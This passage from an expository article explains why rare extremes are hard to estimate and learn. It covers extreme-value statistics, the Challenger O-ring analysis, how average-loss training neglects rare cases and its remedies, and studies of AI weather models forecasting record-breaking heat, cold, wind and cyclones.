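At ten years the three levels are fairly close. At 1,000 years the highest is more than three times the lowest, so an engineer who chose the wrong shape could build a wall a third as high as it needs to be. Yet most values in a few decades of data fall where the three curves nearly coincide.

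A second method makes better use of the record. The analyst sets a high threshold and keeps the amount by which each value exceeds it, so a year with three great floods contributes three values instead of one, and a quiet year contributes none. Above a high enough threshold, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where the shape ξ is the same as for the block maxima but the scale σ is usually different. A lower threshold supplies more data, but it also includes ordinary values that may be little help in estimating the tail.

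Even so, the shape is hard to estimate. With n independent excesses, the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n. Suppose an analyst has 40 excesses, one a year for 40 years, and estimates a shape of 0.1. The standard error is 0.17, and the 95% range runs from about −0.24 to 0.44. This range includes all three shapes in the table and also negative shapes, which would imply an upper limit. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 465 excesses, or as many years at the same rate.

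Pooling records from similar places, as Bertola and colleagues did with European rivers, can supply more values than any single gauge. The pooled records add less information than the same number of independent records would, because one storm can flood many rivers at once. All these formulas also assume that the process stays the same, so under distribution shift even a very long record can give the wrong level.

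### Extrapolating to a cold morning

Extrapolation can also involve conditions a system has never faced. On January 28, 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger at a temperature of about 31°F. The coldest of the 24 earlier shuttle launches had been at 53°F. A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets, and all seven astronauts died.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold might stiffen the seals. They first advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers withdrew the advice after a conference call with NASA. The discussion focused on the seven earlier flights on which O-rings in the relevant joints had shown damage. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so these flights seemed to show no clear link with temperature.

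Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, examined all 23 flights for which NASA had recovered the boosters. The 16 flights without such damage had all taken off at 66°F or above. Including them makes the pattern much clearer, with damage on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 19 above it. The undamaged flights were needed to see how the risk changed with temperature, though they may have looked uninformative because nothing had gone wrong on them.

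Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability p that any one of the six main O-rings would suffer damage at temperature T:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

This gives each ring about a 5% chance of damage at 70°F and about an 82% chance at 31°F, or roughly five of the six rings damaged. Damaged seals did not always fail catastrophically, so they estimated the chance of catastrophic failure separately, at no less than 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

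The extrapolation is uncertain because it covers 22 degrees in which there were no flights. A standard 95% range for the damage probability at 31°F is about 16% to 99%, and even this range assumes that the curve keeps the same form in the cold and that the rings fail independently. But deciding whether to launch did not require a precise figure. The bottom of the range is still three times the risk at 70°F, and postponing the launch would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew.

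### When the model itself may be wrong

All the ranges above assume that the model behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than the calculation. Let X be a disaster and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

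A risk assessment normally reports only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. When that number is tiny, the probability that the argument is unsound and disaster happens anyway can be much larger.

Suppose, for example, that a sea wall can withstand a level of 10 on the scale used in the table of return levels. The sea's chance of exceeding that level in a given year is about 1 in 22,000 if the shape parameter is 0, and about 1 in 100 if it is 0.3. An engineer who is 90% sure that the shape is 0, and thinks it is otherwise 0.3, should put the chance at 0.9 × 1/22,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the shape is 0.3.

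Estimates of smaller probabilities are even more sensitive to errors in the analysis behind them. Suppose a safety study puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Refining the calculation to lower the stated figure to one in a trillion would leave the overall risk almost unchanged. Lowering it would take better reasons to trust the study, or to believe the risk is low even if the study is wrong.

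Serious flaws do occur in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added so much that the yield was about two and a half times their prediction.

The formula is a basic rule of probability, but P(X | not A) is hard to estimate because a flawed argument for safety does not make a disaster likely. Most errors in a proof that a particle collider cannot destroy the Earth would not mean the collider is dangerous. If people could choose P(X | not A) freely, they could make any new activity look intolerably dangerous.

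The number is not always arbitrary, however. If an engineer's calculations for an ordinary bridge are wrong, the record of thousands of similar bridges still suggests that it will probably stand. A new kind of system has no such record, so a high risk is much more plausible if its safety argument is flawed. Adding a second argument that relies on different assumptions can reduce the chance that the whole safety case is flawed. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two teams that trained in the same field and used the same data may make the same mistake, just as separately written programs can contain the same fault.

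## Why models trained on averages neglect rare cases

Rare failures are hard to measure and hard to train out of a system because there are few examples of them. Even those examples may have little effect, because developers usually train a model to minimize its average error.

### Training on average loss

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. Gradient descent reduces the average loss in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, and averages it over a batch of examples. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers that average loss fastest.

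Every example counts equally in the average loss, whatever the stakes. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, 10 of whom have a dangerous disease. A model that labels everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time but wrong about every sick patient. A change that lowers the loss on each sick patient by 1 lowers the average by only 0.001, and would make the average worse if it also raised the loss on each healthy patient by 0.002.

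A large network may be able to fit both common and rare cases, but it tends to learn the common ones first. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that under gradient descent the loss falls more slowly for infrequent words than for frequent ones. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) describes an experiment with 10 common classes of 5,000 images each and 10,240 rare classes of five images each. Gradient descent made negligible progress on the rare classes, even though together they made up about half of the data.

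Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each parameter separately, did learn the rare classes in that experiment. So did Muon, a newer method that evens out the size of an update across its independent directions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that both methods learned frequent facts well and that Muon learned rare ones better than Adam did. Such methods help a model use the rare examples it has, but a model that fits five training images of a class may still fail to recognize a sixth.

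### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng's name for the difficulty is the "curse of rarity", and they support it with a theorem about the gradient. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn example is critical, meaning that it comes from one of the rare, dangerous situations. Let Y be the gradient from one example, for a single parameter. The true gradient, m, is the average of Y over all possible examples. A training program has to estimate it from n draws, and Liu and Feng compare two ways of doing so:

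full average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)/n

filtered average = (Y₁I₁ + Y₂I₂ + … + YₙIₙ)/n

Here I is 1 for a critical example and 0 for an ordinary one. The filtered average still divides by n, so ordinary examples count as zeros.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The gradients of ordinary examples cancel out, so that together they contribute nothing to m.
2. The square of the gradient has the same average among critical examples as in the data as a whole.

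Both averages equal m in expectation under assumption 1, so the filter removes noise without changing the expected value. Liu and Feng prove that if assumption 2 also holds, the variance of the full average is at least 1/p times that of the filtered average.

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For a single draw, the full average has variance E[Y²] − m², where E[Y²] is the average of Y². Filtering replaces all but a share p of the draws with zeros, so by assumption 2 the average square falls to p × E[Y²], and the variance is p × E[Y²] − m². Since p is at most 1, this is no larger than p × E[Y²] − p × m², which is p times the variance of the full average. With n draws, both variances are divided by n, so their ratio is the same.

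Liu and Feng write 1/p as 10^r, where r = −log₁₀ p is the "rarity" of the critical examples, and conclude that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity. Because rarity is a logarithm, this only means that the variance can grow in proportion to 1/p. A one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6, and an event ten times less likely has a rarity of 7.

The assumptions are somewhat in tension. Ordinary examples are most likely to cancel out late in training, when the model has already learned what it can from them. But Liu and Feng defend assumption 2 by pointing to the start of training, when the parameters are random and critical examples produce gradients much like any others. They add that neither assumption has to hold exactly. Their main example is a program that learns to steer other cars into dangerous maneuvers to test a self-driving car. Such a program plausibly learns nothing from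 uneventful traffic, even at the start of training.

A more important limitation is that the theorem compares the two variances only with each other. Training depends on the size of the error relative to m, which shrinks as critical examples become rarer. If the gradient averages a among critical examples, then m = p × a. Let s² be the average square of the gradient. For small p, dividing each variance by m² gives about (s/a)²/p² for the full average and (s/a)²/p for the filtered one, so filtering removes only one of the two factors of 1/p.

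A standard error of 10% of m requires 100 times these numbers of draws. The table assumes p is one in a million and s equals a.

| | Full average | Filtered average |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variance of one draw | 10^12 | 10^6 |
| Draws needed for a 10% error | 10^14 | 10^8 |
| Critical examples among them | 10^8 | 100 |

Filtering cuts the number of draws a millionfold, but someone still has to collect 100 million examples to find 100 critical ones. If each example were a minute on the road, that would be 190 years of nonstop driving.

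The remaining shortage is the same one statisticians face when estimating a small probability p by counting. In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) give the relative error of one draw as √((1 − p)/p), whose square is also about 1/p. They note that better sampling can reduce the number of draws needed until it depends only on the logarithm of p, but this requires a simulator that can produce rare cases on purpose, which is impossible with a fixed set of records.

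### Why forecasts come out too mild

Some models predict a quantity, such as wind speed, and developers often train them to minimize the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose tomorrow has a 90% chance of gusts of 20 km/h and a 10% chance of gusts of 100 km/h.

| Forecast (km/h) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 640 |
| 28 | 576 |
| 100 | 5,760 |

The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 28 km/h, the mean of the possible outcomes, although gusts of 28 km/h will not occur. The average squared error of any forecast is the variance of the outcomes plus the square of the forecast's distance from their mean, so it is smallest when the forecast equals the mean. Even a model with unlimited examples of such days would still predict 28 km/h.

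Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how much variation this removes. Let the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecasts a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best-scoring forecasts vary only half as much as the weather and have an error of 0.75. Forecasts that varied as much as the weather would have an error of 1, no better than predicting the average every day.

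The effect is greatest in the tail. If the weather and the muted forecasts both follow a normal distribution, the weather rises more than three standard deviations above average about once in 740 cases, but the forecasts reach that level about once in a billion.

Weather models trained on averages do worst on small features whose position is hard to predict. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm occurred and once where it was forecast, so predicting a faint storm or none at all often scores better. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI weather models of very different designs. By the fifth day of a forecast, all seven models trained on squared error showed too little fine-scale variation, while the three trained on other measures did not.

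Subich and colleagues corrected much of the problem in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, without collecting new kinds of data. They continued its training with a loss that scores the strength of variation at each scale separately from its position. By their estimate, the smallest features the model represented realistically five or more days ahead shrank from about 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the original model had too little variation below its limit and the retrained one had too much. The improvement also showed in forecasts of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022. Five days ahead, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but only the original made it unrealistically weak.

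Another solution is an ensemble forecast, which could report both 20 and 100 km/h, with a probability for each. Some of the forecasts' mildness comes from the choice of loss function, not from missing examples. Whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data is a separate and disputed question.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Developers can also change how much each example counts. Oversampling repeats the rare examples, undersampling discards some of the common ones, and cost-sensitive learning multiplies the loss on the rare ones. Methods such as SMOTE create new rare examples. In the hospital, giving each sick patient a weight of 999 makes the 10 sick patients count as much as the 9,990 healthy ones. A model that declares everyone healthy then has a weighted accuracy of 50%.

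The weights distort any probabilities the model outputs. A weight of 999 multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 999, so a patient whose true risk is 1 in 1,000 appears to have a risk of 50%. Someone has to divide the predicted odds by 999 before a doctor can use the figure.

Nor do the weights add information. Statisticians measure how much a weighted data set is worth by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

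(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With equal weights, the hospital's effective sample size is 10,000. With a weight of 999 on each sick patient, it falls to 19,980² divided by 9,990,000, or about 40. For the sick patients alone, it is (10w)²/(10w²), which is 10 whatever the weight. If all ten happen to be men over 60, the model can't learn what the disease looks like in a young woman, however heavily they are weighted.

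Testing runs into the same limit. Even if the hospital kept the ten sick patients out of training and the model diagnosed every one correctly, its failure rate on such patients could still be as high as 26% by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Reweighting can therefore help with what Weiss calls relative rarity, but not with absolute rarity. It can also fail on relative rarity if the imbalance is too extreme. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in safety-critical perception for self-driving cars often exceed a million to 1.

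Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights affect a large network early in training but matter less and less once it can separate the classes in its training data perfectly. By then, many different boundaries between the classes may fit the data equally well, and long training can lead to much the same boundary whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the effect mathematically. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameters helps, but Byrd and Lipton say nobody has a principled way to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting.

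Worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes. The developer divides the data into groups, and the program minimizes whichever group's loss is currently highest. The table compares two models on data in which the rare group makes up 1%.

| | Loss on common group | Loss on rare group | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 5 | 0.149 | 5 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.208 | 1 |

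Ordinary training would select A, and worst-group training would select B. If an error in the rare group can kill someone, B is probably the better choice. But worst-group training requires the developer to know the groups in advance, and a network that fits all its training data perfectly has no worst group left to improve. The method can also put too much weight on a group whose loss is high only because many of its labels are wrong.

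### Training on the worst outcomes

Another approach needs no groups. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 1%, and a program can minimize it in place of the overall average. For a loss X and a level α, such as 0.99, *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) gives it as the smallest value, over all choices of y, of

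y + E[(X − y)₊]/(1 − α)

Here (X − y)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds y, or zero if it does not. The best y is the threshold at which the worst cases begin.

In the city where one day in 10,000 costs 100,000 units and every other day costs 1, the threshold for the worst 1% of days is 1. The average excess over it is 0.0001 × 99,999, or about 10. Dividing by 0.01 and adding the threshold gives a conditional value at risk of about 1,001 units, compared with an ordinary average of 11. A planner who minimized conditional value at risk instead of the average would give far more weight to the disaster. But if the planner had only ten years of records and they contained no disaster, the conditional value at risk computed from them would be 1 at every level.

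Focusing on the worst cases also means learning from fewer examples. At a level of 0.99, only ten examples in a data set of 1,000 exceed the threshold, and a batch of 100 contains one on average, so the gradient is very noisy.

Lam and Meesena show that gradient descent can fail on this formula even with a simulator and a sampling method that concentrates on rare cases. They used gradient descent to find an extreme threshold of a normal distribution, starting from zero. With a small step size, progress was extremely slow. With a step size ten times larger, the first step overshot the threshold and the return was just as slow. This happens because the slope differs enormously on the two sides of the threshold. For the worst one in 100,000 cases, the slope is about −50,000 at zero but never exceeds 1 beyond the threshold. They propose a "safe start" on the cautious side of the threshold, where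 a well-chosen step size worked reliably. They still needed the special sampling, because ordinary sampling took 10,000 times as many draws per step to be as stable.

*Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Gamage, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies conditional value at risk to generative models, which produce new examples that resemble their training data. Its method, CVaR-GPA, takes samples from an already trained model and shifts them in small steps toward the real data. Each step reduces the overall difference between the samples and the real data. It also moves the most extreme samples outward if their average size is below that of the most extreme real observations, or inward if it is above.

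Gamage and colleagues tried the method on seven models and four data sets, including 20 years of daily flow at 64 river gauges in the Ohio basin. The error in the tail fell by a factor of 9.8 on average, and 55 of 56 comparisons improved. They define "most extreme" as about three observations regardless of the data set's size, so the correction for 7,305 days of river flow relies on roughly three days. In a test on artificial data, widening the definition to 250 or 750 samples left about five times as much error in the tail.

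Those results show that the method can reproduce a recorded tail, which the original models often did badly. They are much weaker evidence about floods beyond the record, because the error formulas compare the corrected samples with the same observations that guided the correction. A theorem in the paper puts an upper limit on the error in estimating the tail average. The limit does not depend on the number of gauges, but it is inversely proportional to the share of observations that count as extreme. If that share is three in N, the limit grows with N, so the theorem gives no assurance at the setting Gamage and colleagues chose.

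### Broad pretraining

A case can be rare in the data for one task and well documented elsewhere. A hospital may see few patients with botulism, but medical textbooks describe its symptoms, causes and treatment in detail. Pretraining draws on such sources by training a model on a large and varied collection of material before anyone adapts it to a task. A model that has learned from the textbooks may need few hospital records, or none, to recognize the disease.

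Reasoning can extend that knowledge to new combinations. A self-driving car's training data may contain no examples of a trailer carrying traffic lights, but a model that has learned what trailers are for could work out that the lights are cargo and do not control the traffic. Such reasoning is the best hope for handling combinations that developers will never list. It also directly answers the effective-sample-size argument, because it uses information from outside the ten cases.

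Forecasts of world events offer some evidence, since many such events have few close precedents. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the summer of 2024, early language models scored above 0.2 and the better ones about 0.12, compared with 0.096 for a group of top human forecasters. Models pretrained with more computation tended to score better, but this is only a correlation, as newer models also differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues report that later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, did better still in a separate series of tests.

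Garg and colleagues credit Microsoft's Aurora, a weather model trained on several data sets including climate simulations, with showing that a broadly pretrained model can outperform all earlier ones. Yet Aurora still learned by minimizing squared error, and it is one of the seven models whose forecasts came out too smooth.

Text also has a long tail, as the experiments on rare words and facts show, so a pretrained model may have learned little about an event that few people have described. Lee and colleagues also list the scarcity of similar past events among the main obstacles to training better forecasters.

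Even the Brier score is an average, so errors about rare events barely affect it. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a forecaster who calls it impossible will score worse by only one millionth, on average, than one who gives the correct probability. A logarithmic score would penalize that forecaster infinitely, but only if the event happened. In a test with 200 independent questions of this kind, there is an 82% chance that none of the events would happen.

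## Weather beyond the record

Weather is a good test of whether a model can extrapolate, because new records fall every year and forecasts can be checked within days. Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from past weather how the state of the atmosphere at one moment leads to its state some hours later, and repeat that step to forecast further ahead. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF's own physics-based forecasts are the usual standard of comparison.

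AI forecasts now score better on average than physics-based ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), reports that the AI model GenCast outscored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. But a better average doesn't guarantee better forecasts of record-breaking weather. The equations of physics apply at 45 °C just as they do at 35 °C, so a physics-based model has no special limit at the edge of the historical record. An AI model has no such equations, but it might learn how the atmosphere works from milder weather and apply that to more extreme weather.

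### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested that possibility by withholding strong storms from an AI model called FourCastNet. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which falls as a tropical cyclone strengthens. Their threshold was 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. They prepared five versions of the data for 1979–2015:

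| Training set | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| Random | A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms |
| No strong storms | All data with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter |
| No Western Pacific | Such data for the tropical Western Pacific only |
| No North Atlantic | Such data for the tropical North Atlantic only |

Sun and colleagues trained five models on each training set from different random starting points, 25 in all. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these Category 5 storms, but the label is imprecise because more than 20 real storms reached Category 5 in those years. They ran each model from 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

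One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. The models trained on the full and random sets predicted this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

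The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began before a storm crossed the threshold, the models trained without such storms predicted about a day of strengthening and then almost none. When a forecast began after the crossing, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back toward the range in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

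The deprived models were as accurate as the others on global weather and weak cyclones, and they predicted the paths of the strongest storms about equally well. A developer who checked only the usual scores would have seen no sign of a problem. A general shortage of data was not to blame, because the models trained on the random set had lost just as much data and did about as well as those trained on the full set.

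Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a basic relation between pressure and wind in a rotating storm. Near the center, forecasts from the fully trained models violated it about as badly as those from the deprived models. The violation therefore doesn't explain why only the deprived models failed, and forcing a model to satisfy the relation might not fix the failure.

The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather. FourCastNet also gives a single forecast for each starting state, with no probabilities. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they call the extension to other kinds of extreme weather speculative.

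### Learning from other regions

The models did much better when only one ocean's strong storms were removed from the training data. Those trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for all 13 test storms there, with many predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the fully trained models on three storms but were less accurate overall, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. About half of the storms removed from the global set came from the Western Pacific. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better than those trained with no strong storms at all.

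This was somewhat surprising, because the inputs implicitly encode location, and a model could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places. But the knowledge that carried over came from storms of the same kind. Even the training set without strong tropical storms contained many winter storms from farther north and south with pressures below 988 hPa, and these did not help. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive winter storms, whereas tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that moist air releases as it rises, so the same low pressure goes with different winds.

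Similarly, the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was unprecedented there, yet GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, cite this as a sign that models may generalize to a new event that resembles past extremes in other regions. By contrast, Messori and colleagues describe an AI model that forecast cold spells in Europe and Asia well three to four weeks ahead, but less well when the wind pattern had few precedents in its training data.

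An analogue from elsewhere therefore turns a local gray swan into a merely rare event for an AI model, as Bertola and colleagues' pooled records did for European rivers.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues also ran the first large test on records broken in the ordinary course of events. For each of 244,450 places on land, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 for each calendar month of 1979–2017. They then looked for later values that broke these records. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is far smaller, since one heat wave can break records in thousands of neighboring places and on several days.

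They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. Across all weather conditions, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first five days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Results for 2018 were similar.

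Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme local value in the training data. A warning system with this flaw would make its largest errors in the weather that does the most harm.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Some of the evidence, however, comes from looking only at days that turned out to be extreme. This creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster judged only on such days does best by always predicting extreme weather.

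Suppose a town's heat record is 40 °C, and on many summer days there is a 90% chance of 36 °C and a 10% chance of 42 °C. One forecaster always gives the mean, 36.6 °C, and a second always says 42 °C. A third gives both temperatures with their probabilities. The table shows their scores. Lower scores are better, and the third forecaster's squared errors are calculated from the mean.

| Forecast | Squared error on record days | Average squared error on all days | Average Brier score for a record |
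|---|---|---|---|
| 36.6 °C | 29.16 | 3.24 | 0.10 |
| 42 °C | 0 | 32.4 | 0.90 |
| 90% chance of 36 °C, 10% chance of 42 °C | 29.16 | 3.24 | 0.09 |

The second forecaster looks perfect on record days alone, but has an average squared error over all days ten times everyone else's, because nine alarms in ten are false. The Brier score, which compares the stated probability of a record with what happened, ranks the third forecaster first. It is a proper score, meaning that forecasters cannot improve their average score by stating anything other than the true probabilities.

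The Brier score doesn't measure how far the temperature passes the record. For that, meteorologists use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, here called the tail score. It repeats the Brier calculation for every temperature above the record and adds up the results. In the example, the relevant temperatures run from 40 to 42 °C, so each tail score is the Brier score multiplied by two degrees, giving 0.20, 1.80 and 0.18. On days without a record, any probability the forecast gave to passing 40 °C still adds to the score.

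Zhang and colleagues' AI models resemble the first forecaster, because training on average error pulls their forecasts toward the mean. HRES instead shows one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes predicts 42 °C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low, on average, on days selected because they passed a threshold. In the example, it is 5.4 °C too low on every record day. If the threshold rises, the selected days are hotter but the forecast is unchanged, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. The error can therefore increase with the margin even if the model has no upper limit on what it can predict. The proof applies to days on which the forecaster has the same information, whereas real data mix many situations, so it offers another possible explanation of the pattern but does not rule out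 a limit.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and added tests that count false alarms. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts and measured how many records it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. HRES did better than the AI models here too. In another, they compared errors only where GraphCast and HRES had both predicted a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. The dilemma is therefore a weaker objection to their conclusion than to their main comparison of errors.

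Zhang later co-authored *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines how far the choice of score affects the ranking. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on records in 2022. HRES generally had the smallest errors on record days. Under a squared-error score that also counts false alarms, Aurora was generally best, and all three AI models beat HRES at longer ranges. The table shows why the rankings differ.

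| Record | Model | Records missed | Alarms that were false | Records predicted for each that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For every 100 heat records, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. Aurora is better if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, but HRES is better if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm, and in a disaster it usually does far more. The score on which Aurora did best, however, penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Messori and colleagues describe a study of economic value with a similar result,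 in which HRES was worth more where protection is cheap relative to the possible loss, and ECMWF's own AI model where protection is expensive.

Biegert and colleagues found that the four models contained roughly the same information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The models differed mainly in how readily their forecasts exceeded the existing record. A weather service that used Aurora could therefore catch more records by issuing a warning whenever the forecast came close to one, but it would also raise more false alarms. An earlier paper by Biegert and others, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), converted each model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method. AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the more informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds.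 However, the conversion was fitted to the test data, so the result is a best case for what a weather service might achieve.

### Ensembles on record days

A more direct way to avoid comparing a mean with a single guess is to compare ensembles, because they give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this for heat in 2022, comparing ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles: Google DeepMind's 64-member WeatherNext 2 and a 56-member version of GenCast.

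Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. When London broke its heat record on July 19, 2022, for example, every physics-based member predicted too low a temperature, even 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, GenCast in particular, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

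These percentages come only from record days, so they are open to the same objection as the forecast errors that Zhang and colleagues reported. An ensemble whose members ranged from freezing to 60 °C would never miss a record. Wessel and colleagues therefore also evaluated the forecasts on all days, using proper scores. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted, compared with 1.48 times for the physics-based ensemble.

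Much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble came from a spread that was too narrow, especially on the warm side. Weather services commonly correct this statistically. After a standard correction, only 9% to 16% of records were above every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. However, the correction went too far, and the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 records for each one that occurred. Its Brier score improved by 14% but was still well short of the AI ensembles' scores. The large gap in missed records is therefore poor evidence that physics-based models can't forecast record heat, though the AI ensembles did give better probabilities.

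Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, and to records broken by wide margins. They tested forecasts made two to ten days ahead by four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' tail scores at the old record were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat, and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the AI models were 16% to 19% better, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

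They then moved the threshold beyond the record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes for that month. For heat, the AI models' advantage grew, whereas it should have disappeared if they had a hard limit near the old record. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the four AI models' tail scores were 55% to 62% better for forecasts two days ahead.

The result for heat is weaker than it looks. Only 28 observations went that far beyond the record, some probably from the same heat wave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such extreme heat more than eight times too often, so the AI models could score well mainly by avoiding false alarms. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's. Even with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in the tail score came from days when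 no record was broken.

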